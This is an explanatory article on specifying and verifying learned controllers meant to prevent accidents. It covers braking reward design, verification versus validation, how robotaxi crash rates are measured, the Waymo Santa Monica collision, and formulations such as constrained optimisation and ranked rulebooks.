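# Specifying and verifying learned controllers whose objective is to prevent accidents

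## What it means to define a safe controller by its results

A learned controller is a control system whose decision rule comes from optimisation or training rather than being written by an engineer. Researchers have built such controllers to brake cars for pedestrians, keep aircraft apart and advise doctors on treating sepsis. They often start from an outcome objective, which is a result they want in the world, such as few collisions, and use optimisation to find the actions that produce it. Outcome objectives suit problems where nobody can list in advance every situation the controller will meet. However, the optimisation works on a formula, which is only somebody's attempt to write down what "few collisions" should mean.

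### An emergency brake built two ways

An engineer who designs an automatic emergency brake by hand writes rules for how it responds. One rule might be to brake fully if a pedestrian is in the lane and the car will reach them in less than two seconds. A colleague can read that rule, dispute the two-second threshold and check any recorded drive against the rule. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) described most braking systems of the time as collections of such rules. They argued that these rules could not handle everything that happens on real roads, and instead trained a controller in simulation.

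Ten times a second, their controller receives the latest five readings of the car's speed and of the pedestrian's position relative to the car. It then picks one of four actions: keep the current speed, or slow down at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared. The rule that maps each situation to an action is the policy. After each action the simulator returns the reward, a number that scores what just happened. Engineers who count penalties instead call the number a cost and minimise it. In this design every score is a penalty. Slowing down loses points, and more of them the farther away the pedestrian is, which discourages the car from stopping for somebody 80 metres away. Crossing a line 3 metres short of a pedestrian who is in the road loses 100 points, plus a little extra for speed.

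Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a policy π that quantity is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the encounter, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that chance decides, such as the car's starting speed and whether the pedestrian steps out at all. Nothing in the formula is an instruction to brake. In the example run that Chae and colleagues plot, the car begins to slow about 20 metres from the pedestrian, gently and then hard, and stops about 5 metres short. It does so because policies of that sort lost fewer points, on average, than the others the search came across.

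A controller must respect a constraint whatever it would gain by breaking it, whereas the 100-point penalty for a collision can be outweighed by gains elsewhere. With the weights that Chae and colleagues published, and with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, slowing the car by 1 m/s at a distance of 80 metres loses 6.5 points. Considered by itself, that is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about six percentage points. The researchers chose their weights to balance caution against progress, and warned that a poor balance makes a controller either too conservative or reckless. A true constraint needs no balancing, but there may be no policy that satisfies it, since no braking rule can guarantee the safety of someone who steps out one metre in front of a moving car.

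### From the wish to the behaviour

Engineers choose a measurable outcome to represent what people want, then write a training objective that should lead to that outcome. Training on the objective produces a policy, which controls the vehicle's behaviour once installed. Each step can lose part of what people wanted, and the small field of braking research already has an example for each.

Roughly, people want an emergency brake to keep anyone from getting hurt. Chae and colleagues counted crossings of the 3-metre line. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019), a later study of the same problem, defines an accident as the car being inside a "safe box" around the crossing point while the pedestrian crosses. Both measures are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome people care about. They err on the cautious side by including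 some close passes that would hurt nobody, but they leave out crashes in which the driver behind runs into a car that has just braked hard.

The training objective has to weigh the outcome against other things, and the weights can imply judgements that nobody intended. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty grow with the square of the car's speed, to reflect the worse injuries of a fast impact and to give the controller a reason to slow down even when it could no longer avoid the pedestrian. But with their published weights, the penalty is 102.8 points for a collision at 60 km/h and 100.1 for one at 10 km/h, although few people would call those two accidents nearly equal. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) has much the same aim but uses a different formula: a penalty for a collision, a penalty for stopping too early, and a fixed bonus at every other step. Smooth driving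 is also one of its stated aims, yet the formula penalizes hard braking or hard throttle only when there is a collision. A jerky drive that ends safely therefore scores the same at each step as a smooth one.

Even a sensible objective can yield a bad policy, because training may fail to find a good one. In the training runs of Chae and colleagues, collisions were so rare that the learning algorithm seldom had one to learn from, and the policy kept fluctuating. The researchers then stored collisions separately, in a "trauma memory", and mixed ten of them into every training batch alongside 32 ordinary experiences. With this change and the same reward formula, the policy settled after about 2,000 simulated encounters.

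The last translation takes the policy from the simulator to its operating domain, the places, conditions and traffic in which its designers intend it to work. Every simulated pedestrian crossed the road at 2 to 4 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk, so how the policy would treat somebody crossing slowly with a stick is unknown. The simulator also supplied the pedestrian's position, with slight noise, while a real car must first find the pedestrian in a camera image. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% likely in the next, though a human sees no difference between the frames. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that uncertainty and meaning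 can get lost at each boundary between sensing, perception, planning and physical action. Strong test scores for one model therefore do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

### Judging a decision and judging an outcome

"Brake within 0.5 seconds of detecting a pedestrian in the lane" is a property, a precise statement about behaviour that a proof can establish or a single counterexample can refute. One logged delay of 0.7 seconds would refute this one. No single event can refute "few accidents", because it describes a long run of driving. Suppose one controller averages one collision per million kilometres and another averages ten. Over 10,000 trips of 100 km each, the first completes about 9,999 without a collision and the second about 9,990, so an inspector who checks a single trip will almost always see no collision, whichever controller is driving.

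A collision also does not show that the decision before it was wrong. Chae and colleagues tested their controller in 10,000 simulated trials for each of several values of the time left before the car would reach the pedestrian. The controller avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds, but not when it had less. After examining the braking records, they concluded that in those collisions the car had braked fully but was going too fast to stop in time. A collision count does not distinguish these runs from any in which a controller failed to respond to a clear warning. A controller can also brake far too late and still avoid a collision because the pedestrian turns back.

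An outcome objective and a property are different kinds of requirement, and engineers have no settled way to state both at once. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. Participants defined safety in ways ranging from explicit constraints, such as never exceeding the speed limit, to empirical measures, such as miles driven without an accident. They left open how to design a specification language that covers both absolute and statistical definitions.

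### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, are what people wanted. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, summarizes these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?", but notes that other authors define the terms differently.

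A controller can satisfy the half-second rule and still hit a pedestrian. The rule requires the controller to command braking within 0.5 seconds whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in the lane 20 metres ahead or less. Suppose someone proves that a controller does this for every possible input, as researchers can now do for some properties of some trained networks. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 8.3 metres in half a second. Braking at 9.8 metres per second squared, it needs another 14.2 metres to stop, which makes 22.5 in all. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the controller uses the whole half-second before braking as hard as it can, the car will hit the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. The rule also doesn't specify how hard to brake, and with the gentlest of the four settings above, 2.9 metres per second squared, the impact comes at about 52 km/h. If the detector misses the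 pedestrian altogether, the controller can satisfy the rule without braking at all.

The proof is correct, but the statement it establishes does not protect the pedestrian, and further work on the proof would not reveal this. Somebody has to think about stopping distances, wet roads and missed detections, and then change the specification. *Software Testing and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) distinguishes requirements analysis, which describes the problem, from requirements specification, which describes a proposed solution, and says that confusing the two damages verification as well as validation. Here the problem is a person in the path of a car. The half-second rule is one proposed solution, and the proof concerns only that rule.

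Limited evidence suggests that people have trouble spotting a bad specification, even when they read it carefully. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, sets of constraints for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and still let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a sequel also called *STL*, with a subtitle that begins "Still Tricky Logic", tried active learning as a way to help people make such judgements. Certification differs from these studies in that specialists have months and can run simulations, but a grid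 game is also far simpler than traffic.

### Why the specification is hard to write

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) explain why learning makes each of these harder to supply. The system may have thousands of parameters and may keep changing as new data arrive. For a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter in the environment. If they cautiously assume that other road users could do anything, the checker reports many crashes that would never happen.

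The property to be verified can also be hard to define. Consider a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image. To specify it as engineers specify a sorting program, someone would have to define mathematically which images contain a human. Nobody knows how to do that, which is a large part of why engineers use learning for the task. Seshia and colleagues also point out that formal methods mostly work with statements that are true or false, while machine learning works with rewards and costs that come in degrees. A controller can improve its total reward while breaking a true-or-false requirement more often, and there is no standard way to weigh one against the other. They suggest logics that return a quantity, which measures by how much a controller meets or misses a requirement.

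Their main advice is to leave the learned component unspecified and instead require the whole vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every other object while in motion. This requirement is much easier to write down and needs no definition of a human, but it does not make validation any easier. A car that never moves satisfies it. A large minimum distance rules out narrow streets with parked cars on both sides, while a small one permits passing very close to a child at speed. Someone still has to choose the distance and specify how it should vary.

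Burton and colleagues call the underlying problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is implicit and often ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They attribute it to the complexity of the systems, to operating domains too complex and changeable to describe in full, and to the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human judgement. For example, a driver will cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, against the letter of the law, and the drivers behind expect this even though people have never written the exception down.

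Their medical case is the AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Doctors intend to treat and cure the patient. The system approximates this goal by sorting the patient into one of 750 states, using 48 recorded variables, and choosing doses with a high predicted probability of moving the patient to a better-scoring state. Because electronic records do not capture every way a body gains or loses fluid, the system may recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

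Learning spares engineers from specifying what a system should do in each situation, but Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap remains, because engineers must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent. In practice, developers narrow the gap by restricting the system. They confine a driverless car to mapped districts, restrict learning to parts with limited effect on safety, or keep a human in charge of the final decision. Each measure sacrifices some of the function that made the system attractive, and the human in charge may come to accept whatever the system recommends. Burton and colleagues expected manufacturers to keep amending specifications after release, as they learned how the vehicles behaved in traffic and how much the acceptable level of safety varies between countries.

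## Choosing which accidents to count and how few are acceptable

An accident rate is a number of events divided by an amount of driving, and calling it low means comparing it with something. Setting an acceptable rate therefore requires choosing which events to count, how to weight them by severity, how to measure the amount of driving, and whose driving to use for comparison. The fullest public argument about these choices concerns robotaxis, especially those of Waymo, which Alphabet owns.

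### Which events count

The broadest count includes any contact. US robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimated that no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 43% of the crashes it had reported by early 2026. Such bumps usually leave dents and scratches. Waymo gives no human rate for comparison because it cannot estimate one with much certainty. Counting every contact would make human drivers look safer than they are relative to robotaxis, because a robotaxi's sensors record minor bumps that a person may not report.

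Counting only injuries removes most of this problem, but the answer can still depend on whose record is used. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the police did not report any injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, wrote in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that she reported minor injuries and needed no medical transport.

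Deaths are harder to miscount, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long way before its death rate can be estimated reliably. Near misses are far more common. Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A fixed distance works less well on a street, where cars routinely pass within a couple of metres of each other.

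The choice of event changes the results even within one company's data. By February 2026 Waymo was reporting 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than its human benchmark, 81% fewer with any reported injury and 90% fewer with a serious injury or worse. These totals are similar, but the figures for single cities vary more. Austin had the largest reduction in airbag crashes (94%), followed by San Francisco (83%), while San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes (89%, compared with 81% in Austin). In Los Angeles the reduction was 77% for airbag crashes and 62% for injury crashes. Los Angeles and Austin also showed a 100% reduction in serious injuries, which means only that none had happened there yet.

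Regulators count events that injury statistics leave out. An investigation that NHTSA opened into Waymo's cars in 2024 began with 22 reports of unexpected driving and later covered collisions with gates and chains, and cars driving in the opposing lane with oncoming traffic nearby. The events that anger the public are different again. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) recalls the outcry after a Waymo car ran over and killed KitKat, a San Francisco shop cat whose death would not appear in any of the figures above.

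### Weighting by severity

A plain count treats a bruise and a fractured skull alike. Weighting injuries by severity can correct this, but the choice of weights can determine which fleet looks safer. Suppose one fleet has 20 minor injuries and 1 serious one, while another with the same mileage has 5 minor and 2 serious. If a serious injury counts as 10 minor ones, the first fleet scores 30 and the second 25, so the second looks safer. If it counts as 20, the scores are 40 and 45, so the first looks safer. The ranking changes at a weight of 15, and traffic data cannot determine whether the right weight is above or below that.

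Researchers can estimate the probability that each collision seriously injures somebody and add up these probabilities, which avoids sorting injuries into grades. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure of serious injury risk to simulated reconstructions of real fatal crashes, with Waymo's driving software in the role of the driver responding to somebody else's dangerous move. In the 16 cases where a conflict developed, the software removed 93% of the serious injury risk, and a model of an attentive human driver removed 84%. The human model made five of the collisions milder without avoiding them, and a count of collisions would not reflect that improvement.

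### Miles, hours and trips

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet works in a city centre. In a year it drives 10 million miles in 1 million hours, averaging 10 mph, and has 30 injury crashes. Human drivers across the metropolitan area average 30 mph and have 2 injury crashes per million miles.

| | Fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 3 | 2 |
| Injury crashes per million hours | 30 | 60 |

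The fleet's accident rate is 50% higher than human drivers' per mile but half theirs per hour, and both figures are correct. Someone who needs to get across town has reason to prefer the per-mile rate, because time spent sitting in traffic lowers the hourly one. For a pedestrian, the useful figure would be the risk per encounter with a car, but hardly anyone records the encounters between human drivers and pedestrians in which nothing happens. Dividing by trips is also difficult, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers. The car in the Santa Monica collision had just dropped someone off and was empty, so it is unclear which trip, if any, the collision belongs to.

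Much of the disagreement in the table comes from comparing different roads. The human figures include motorways, where people cover many miles quickly and have few crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers on the fleet's own streets, during the hours when the fleet works, have 4 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet then has 25% fewer injury crashes per mile than they do, and it appeared to fail because of where it drives.

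Waymo made this argument about its own record in July 2026, when it announced two studies of how time and place affect such comparisons. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reports that the company contrasted a Tuesday morning motorway commute with driving through a nightlife district at two in the morning. CleanTechnica objected that the age of the cars matters too. Because robotaxis are new, it argued, they should be compared with people driving new cars that have modern driver assistance, and it did not see Waymo doing this. Correcting for place and hour raises the human crash rate used in the comparison wherever robotaxis drive on harder streets, but correcting for the age of the car would probably lower it.

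### Better than whom

The easiest standard to state is that a controller should have fewer accidents than the average driver. Car crashes kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and a fleet that beat the average would save some of them even if it drove no better than a good human. But *Better Than Whom?* (Changing Lanes, 2026) points out that the average includes people who are drunk, texting or still learning. A sober, attentive driver who switches to a robotaxi that is only slightly better than that average may be increasing their risk.

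Waymo also uses a stricter comparison. In Waymo (2022), the company described building a model driver that avoids the human errors that contribute most often to crashes. It calls the model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This is the attentive driver that Scanlon and colleagues used. Given a developing collision, the model predicts when such a person would react, and a simulation then works out whether the two vehicles still hit each other and how hard. It can be applied to a single crash, which an average cannot. But it addresses only one of the two factors in an accident rate:

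$$\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{mile}}=\frac{\text{conflicts}}{\text{mile}}\times\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{conflict}}$$

NIEON is a standard for the second factor. A controller could react faster than any human in every conflict and still have more collisions than human drivers if it got into conflicts three times as often.

A fixed numerical limit doesn't use human driving as a benchmark. Engineers like such limits because they can divide the total among the parts of a system, and because the limit doesn't change when human driving gets better or worse. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allows manufacturers to use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. At 30 mph, that figure is equivalent to one death per 300 million miles. At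 10 mph, the speed of the invented fleet above, it is one per 100 million miles, which allows three times as many deaths per mile. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. It requires developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

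The remaining standard is the conduct of a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to the surroundings before anything goes wrong. Its best-known advocate is Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. He pointed out to Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Older drivers must then be safer mostly because they enter fewer conflicts, which is the first factor in the formula. The standard's weakness is that nobody has written down what a careful and competent driver does in every situation, the same difficulty that led engineers to use outcome objectives.

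### Fewer accidents and new victims

Koopman also objects to judging a fleet by its total, because a lower total can hide new risk to a particular group. If human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and the automated cars that replace them injure 40 and 30, serious injuries fall by 30% overall but those to pedestrians rise by half. The extra risk falls on people who may never ride in the cars. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he adds that statistical claims will not win public acceptance by themselves and that "better than a human driver" has to hold crash by crash. One of his examples is stopped school buses, where he reads the available data as suggesting that Waymo does perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

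One reply is that the 40 occupants who escape injury matter too, and that keeping the cars off the road until they are safer for pedestrians would leave those occupants to be injured. Changing Lanes takes these injuries seriously but argues that the same reasoning would justify deploying any system that beat the average, however it behaved around children, and that few people would accept this trade if it were stated plainly.

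A rule against harming any group would also fail every fleet for a statistical reason, because anyone who sorts crash victims into enough groups will find one whose figures have risen by chance. A regulator can deal with that by naming the groups in advance and setting the largest increase it will tolerate. Some of the data for this exist, since Waymo breaks down its comparison with human drivers by type of crash.

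The strict form of the crash-by-crash test is harder to defend. A fleet that halves the number of crashes will not make the same mistakes as the drivers it replaces, and a careful person would have avoided some of its remaining crashes. Scanlon and colleagues reported that Waymo's software left a lower risk of serious injury than the attentive-driver model in every simulated event, which comes close to what Koopman asks for. But all of those events began with a dangerous move by another driver, so the result is little evidence of whether the software creates dangers of its own.

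### What the rules require

Great Britain has chosen the careful and competent human driver as its standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously both safely and legally, and must publish a statement of safety principles that explains what "safely" means. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety is better than it would be without those vehicles. A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second. If cheap robotaxis drew people off trains and buses, the extra traffic might increase the number of people hurt even if every car drove as well as a careful human.

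The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), vehicles should predict and respond to hazards proactively, and should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That wording only partly answers Koopman's objection about groups, because it allows some increase in risk and does not specify how much. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should also use data from comparable locations and circumstances. The citywide human average in the table above would not meet that condition.

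In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that the draft is too weak. It asks vehicles to "seek to" minimise risk, but they want it to require active steps. It also asks vehicles to be "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists, which they consider weaker than the careful and competent standard. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by contrast, the industry body techUK welcomes the decision to base the principles on behaviours rather than numerical targets, and asks officials to apply them flexibly. As of October 2026, the government was still analysing responses and Parliament had yet to approve a final text. Much of the Act was not in force at the start of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

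techUK supports the British standard partly because it matches international regulation. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, forbids a system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and uses a competent and careful human driver as the yardstick for what is preventable.

In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, does much of its work after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and report crashes, and NHTSA investigates possible defects. It can therefore ask how cautious a robotaxi should have been without having defined caution beforehand, as it did after the collision in Santa Monica.

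### The Santa Monica collision

The NTSB based its preliminary account on video from a school camera and the car. At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, the Waymo car dropped off its passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

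Five days later, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not published an impact speed, and The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure is difficult to verify because Waymo has released no video. Still, the claim is plausible, and the difference matters because impact energy grows with the square of speed. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph.

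The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. It later asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers to these questions are blank.

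Waymo's comparison begins when the girl comes into view, and NHTSA's begins earlier. Some arithmetic on Waymo's own figures shows how much that matters. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v_0$ with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ reaches the end of that distance at speed $v$, where

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

If the Waymo car's impact speed was 6 mph, $2ad$ was $17^2-6^2=253$, in mph squared. The speed limit had been 15 mph until 40 feet earlier. At that speed, $v_0^2$ would have been 225, which is less than 253, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached her.

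The calculation also applies to the modelled human, who reacts later and so has less road to brake in. If that driver also starts at 17 mph, $2ad$ is $17^2-14^2=93$. The same driver would have hit the girl at about 23 mph or more if driving at the 25 mph limit. If that driver had already slowed to 10 mph because of the queue and the school, the car would have touched her at under 3 mph, if at all. These figures are rough because they assume steady braking from a fixed point and ignore where the girl would have been by the time a slower car arrived. But they show that the robotaxi did better than an attentive driver going 17 or 25 mph would have, and worse than one who had slowed to 10.

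Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how fast careful people drive down that street at drop-off time, which nobody seems to have measured. Koopman thinks a careful driver would have slowed down, because a child appearing between stopped cars outside a school is ordinary at that hour. Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replied in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit while many people in school zones do not. Both may be right, since Riggs is describing how people actually drive rather than how they should.

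The comparison could start even earlier, with the choice of route. Koopman told Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route. But the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school, so avoiding the area would have meant refusing the trip.

Waymo has evidence that its software can anticipate danger. In 2022 it reported that, in an earlier set of simulations, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. In June 2026 it announced a new model driver, ReD, built with researchers at Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas ReD also simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about other road users, chooses between braking and swerving, and can avoid a conflict before it begins. ReD is closer to the driver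 Koopman has in mind, but Waymo helped build the standard by which it will judge its own cars. The announcement doesn't include a result for Santa Monica.

Changing Lanes, though sympathetic to Koopman, describes the drawbacks of starting the comparison earlier. If nobody defines reasonable caution in advance, investigators can find after any crash that the car should have been more careful, and no controller could be cleared. Explanations given after crashes may also become rules, until companies avoid busy streets because they could not defend a single crash there. The essay finds the complaint about hindsight weak in this case, since the school, the crossing guard and the queue were all visible beforehand. It proposes fixed requirements for extra caution in easily specified places, such as school zones and roadworks. For crashes elsewhere, it proposes full disclosure, with a commitment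 from regulators that a bad outcome does not by itself imply fault.

Such requirements would turn part of the careful driver's judgement into properties that engineers can check, but someone would still have to decide where they apply. A rule limited to the 15 mph stretch would have stopped applying 40 feet before the spot where the girl was hit, while a rule for the whole school zone would have covered her. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gave no outcome.

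## Writing the outcome as an objective a learner can optimise

A learning algorithm needs a formula that scores any policy it tries, including one that avoids accidents by never moving the car. It cannot train directly on a target accident rate, even one that everyone accepts. Engineers write the formula in five main ways, which differ mostly in how they resolve conflicts between safety and reaching the destination.

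As an example of such a conflict, suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow two-way street and blocks the car's lane. The car can pass only by using the oncoming lane, part of which the van hides. It has three possible policies, with these invented figures:

| Policy | Average delay | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 120 seconds | 0 |
| Edge out, look, then pass | 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 |
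| Pull out at once | 5 seconds | 1 in 10,000 |

Most people would probably want the car to edge out.

### A price for every harm

The usual form is a weighted sum, which engineers have also used for aircraft collision avoidance. The designer lists the harms that matter, gives each one a weight and adds them up:

$$\text{cost}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(w_1c_1(s_t,a_t)+\dots+w_nc_n(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

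Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $c_i$ measures how much of harm $i$ occurs at that step. In the van example, the objective to minimise is the average delay in seconds plus $w$ times the chance of a collision. If $w$ is 100,000, pulling out at once gives 15 and edging out gives 20.1, so pulling out is best. If $w$ is a million, edging out gives 21 and is best by a wide margin. If $w$ is a billion, edging out gives 1,020, and waiting is best.

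Weighted sums of harms are popular mainly because any standard learning algorithm can optimise them. But the best policy is guaranteed only to have the lowest total, with no limit on any single harm. The designer also has to choose every weight, and few people have a considered view of how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision. Before training, the designer can at least calculate the risk that a set of weights would allow.

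In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that many driving studies use a fixed collision penalty, which is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They also describe an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks a car's path. If the car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 100 points for a collision, which ends the episode, it scores higher by driving into the obstacle when the expected wait is longer than 100 seconds.

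### A limit on expected accidents

A designer who finds it easier to name an acceptable accident rate than a price can use a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

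$J_R$ is the expected total reward (here, the delay with a minus sign), $J_C$ is the expected number of collisions, and $d$ is the limit. Learning algorithms usually handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which works as an adjustable price for collisions:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

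The learner looks for the policy with the highest $L$ at the current weight on collisions. The algorithm then raises the weight if collisions exceeded the limit and lowers it if they were below it, with $\eta$ setting the size of the change. At any fixed weight, $L$ is a weighted sum, so the method searches for the weight that produces the accident rate the designer asked for.

Suppose the limit for the van is 1 collision in 100,000 encounters. Pulling out at once carries ten times that risk, while edging out is well within the limit. Edging out every time would leave some of the permitted risk unused, so the best policy under the formula is to pull out at once in one encounter out of 11 and edge out in the others. This raises expected collisions to exactly 1 in 100,000 and cuts the average delay from 20 seconds to 18.6. The designer can prevent this mixing by requiring the car always to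 act the same way in the same situation, but the optimised policy can still take more risk in one street and less in another.

The limit holds only in the environment where the learner trained, and only if the algorithm can estimate $J_C$ well, which is hard when collisions are rare. If the car always pulls out at once, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 simulated encounters contain no collision, and the algorithm lowers the collision penalty after each of them. The occasional batch with a collision then raises it sharply. Even with perfect estimates the penalty may not settle, because always pulling out scores best when the penalty is below about 151,500 seconds per collision, and always edging out scores best when it is above that.

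### Forbidding a dangerous state

An average can hide a small number of reckless decisions, but a ban applies to each one. The designer picks a set $F$ of forbidden states, such as being in the oncoming lane with an oncoming vehicle less than 50 metres away, and requires

$$s_t\notin F\quad\text{for every } t \text{ in every possible run.}$$

Caution in one street then does not allow the controller to enter $F$ in another. Mathematically, this is the constrained form with a limit of zero on expected visits to $F$ instead of a limit on expected collisions. In training, however, a limit of zero means that the penalty weight on those visits can only rise, and simulated runs without a visit to $F$, however many there are, cannot show that the true expectation is zero.

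Engineers can instead enforce a ban outside the reward. PlusAI (2026), which develops software for self-driving trucks, describes a learned planner that proposes several trajectories. A separate layer, called Guardrails, screens them with collision checks before the truck follows one. The company gives no figures for how well the layer works. In principle, such a layer rejects an unsafe trajectory however highly the planner scored it, provided the check correctly predicts what other road users will do.

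A ban must also cover states from which the forbidden state is unavoidable. Suppose the car needs 3 seconds to get round the van and can see only 40 metres along the oncoming lane. A vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.9 seconds, so the ban must apply before the car pulls out. If the designer assumes oncoming vehicles may travel at any speed, the ban rules out passing, and the car waits for the van to leave.

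### A strict order of priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking rules instead of pricing them, and used the method on cars developed by nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement. When the rules form a single ranked list, outcome $x$ is better than outcome $y$ if, for some rule $k$,

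$$v_k(x)<v_k(y)\quad\text{and}\quad v_i(x)=v_i(y)\ \text{for every higher-ranked rule } i$$

where $v_i$ is the violation of rule $i$. In other words, the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ decides between them. Designers may also leave some rules unranked against each other, in which case some pairs of outcomes have no winner.

The designer chooses how to measure violations of each rule and ranks the rules, but does not have to set weights for trading one against another. No gain on a lower rule can justify a worse violation of a higher one, which can be too strict. If the rules are, in order, to avoid collisions, stay in lane and avoid delay, a car will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van because staying in lane ranks above avoiding delay.

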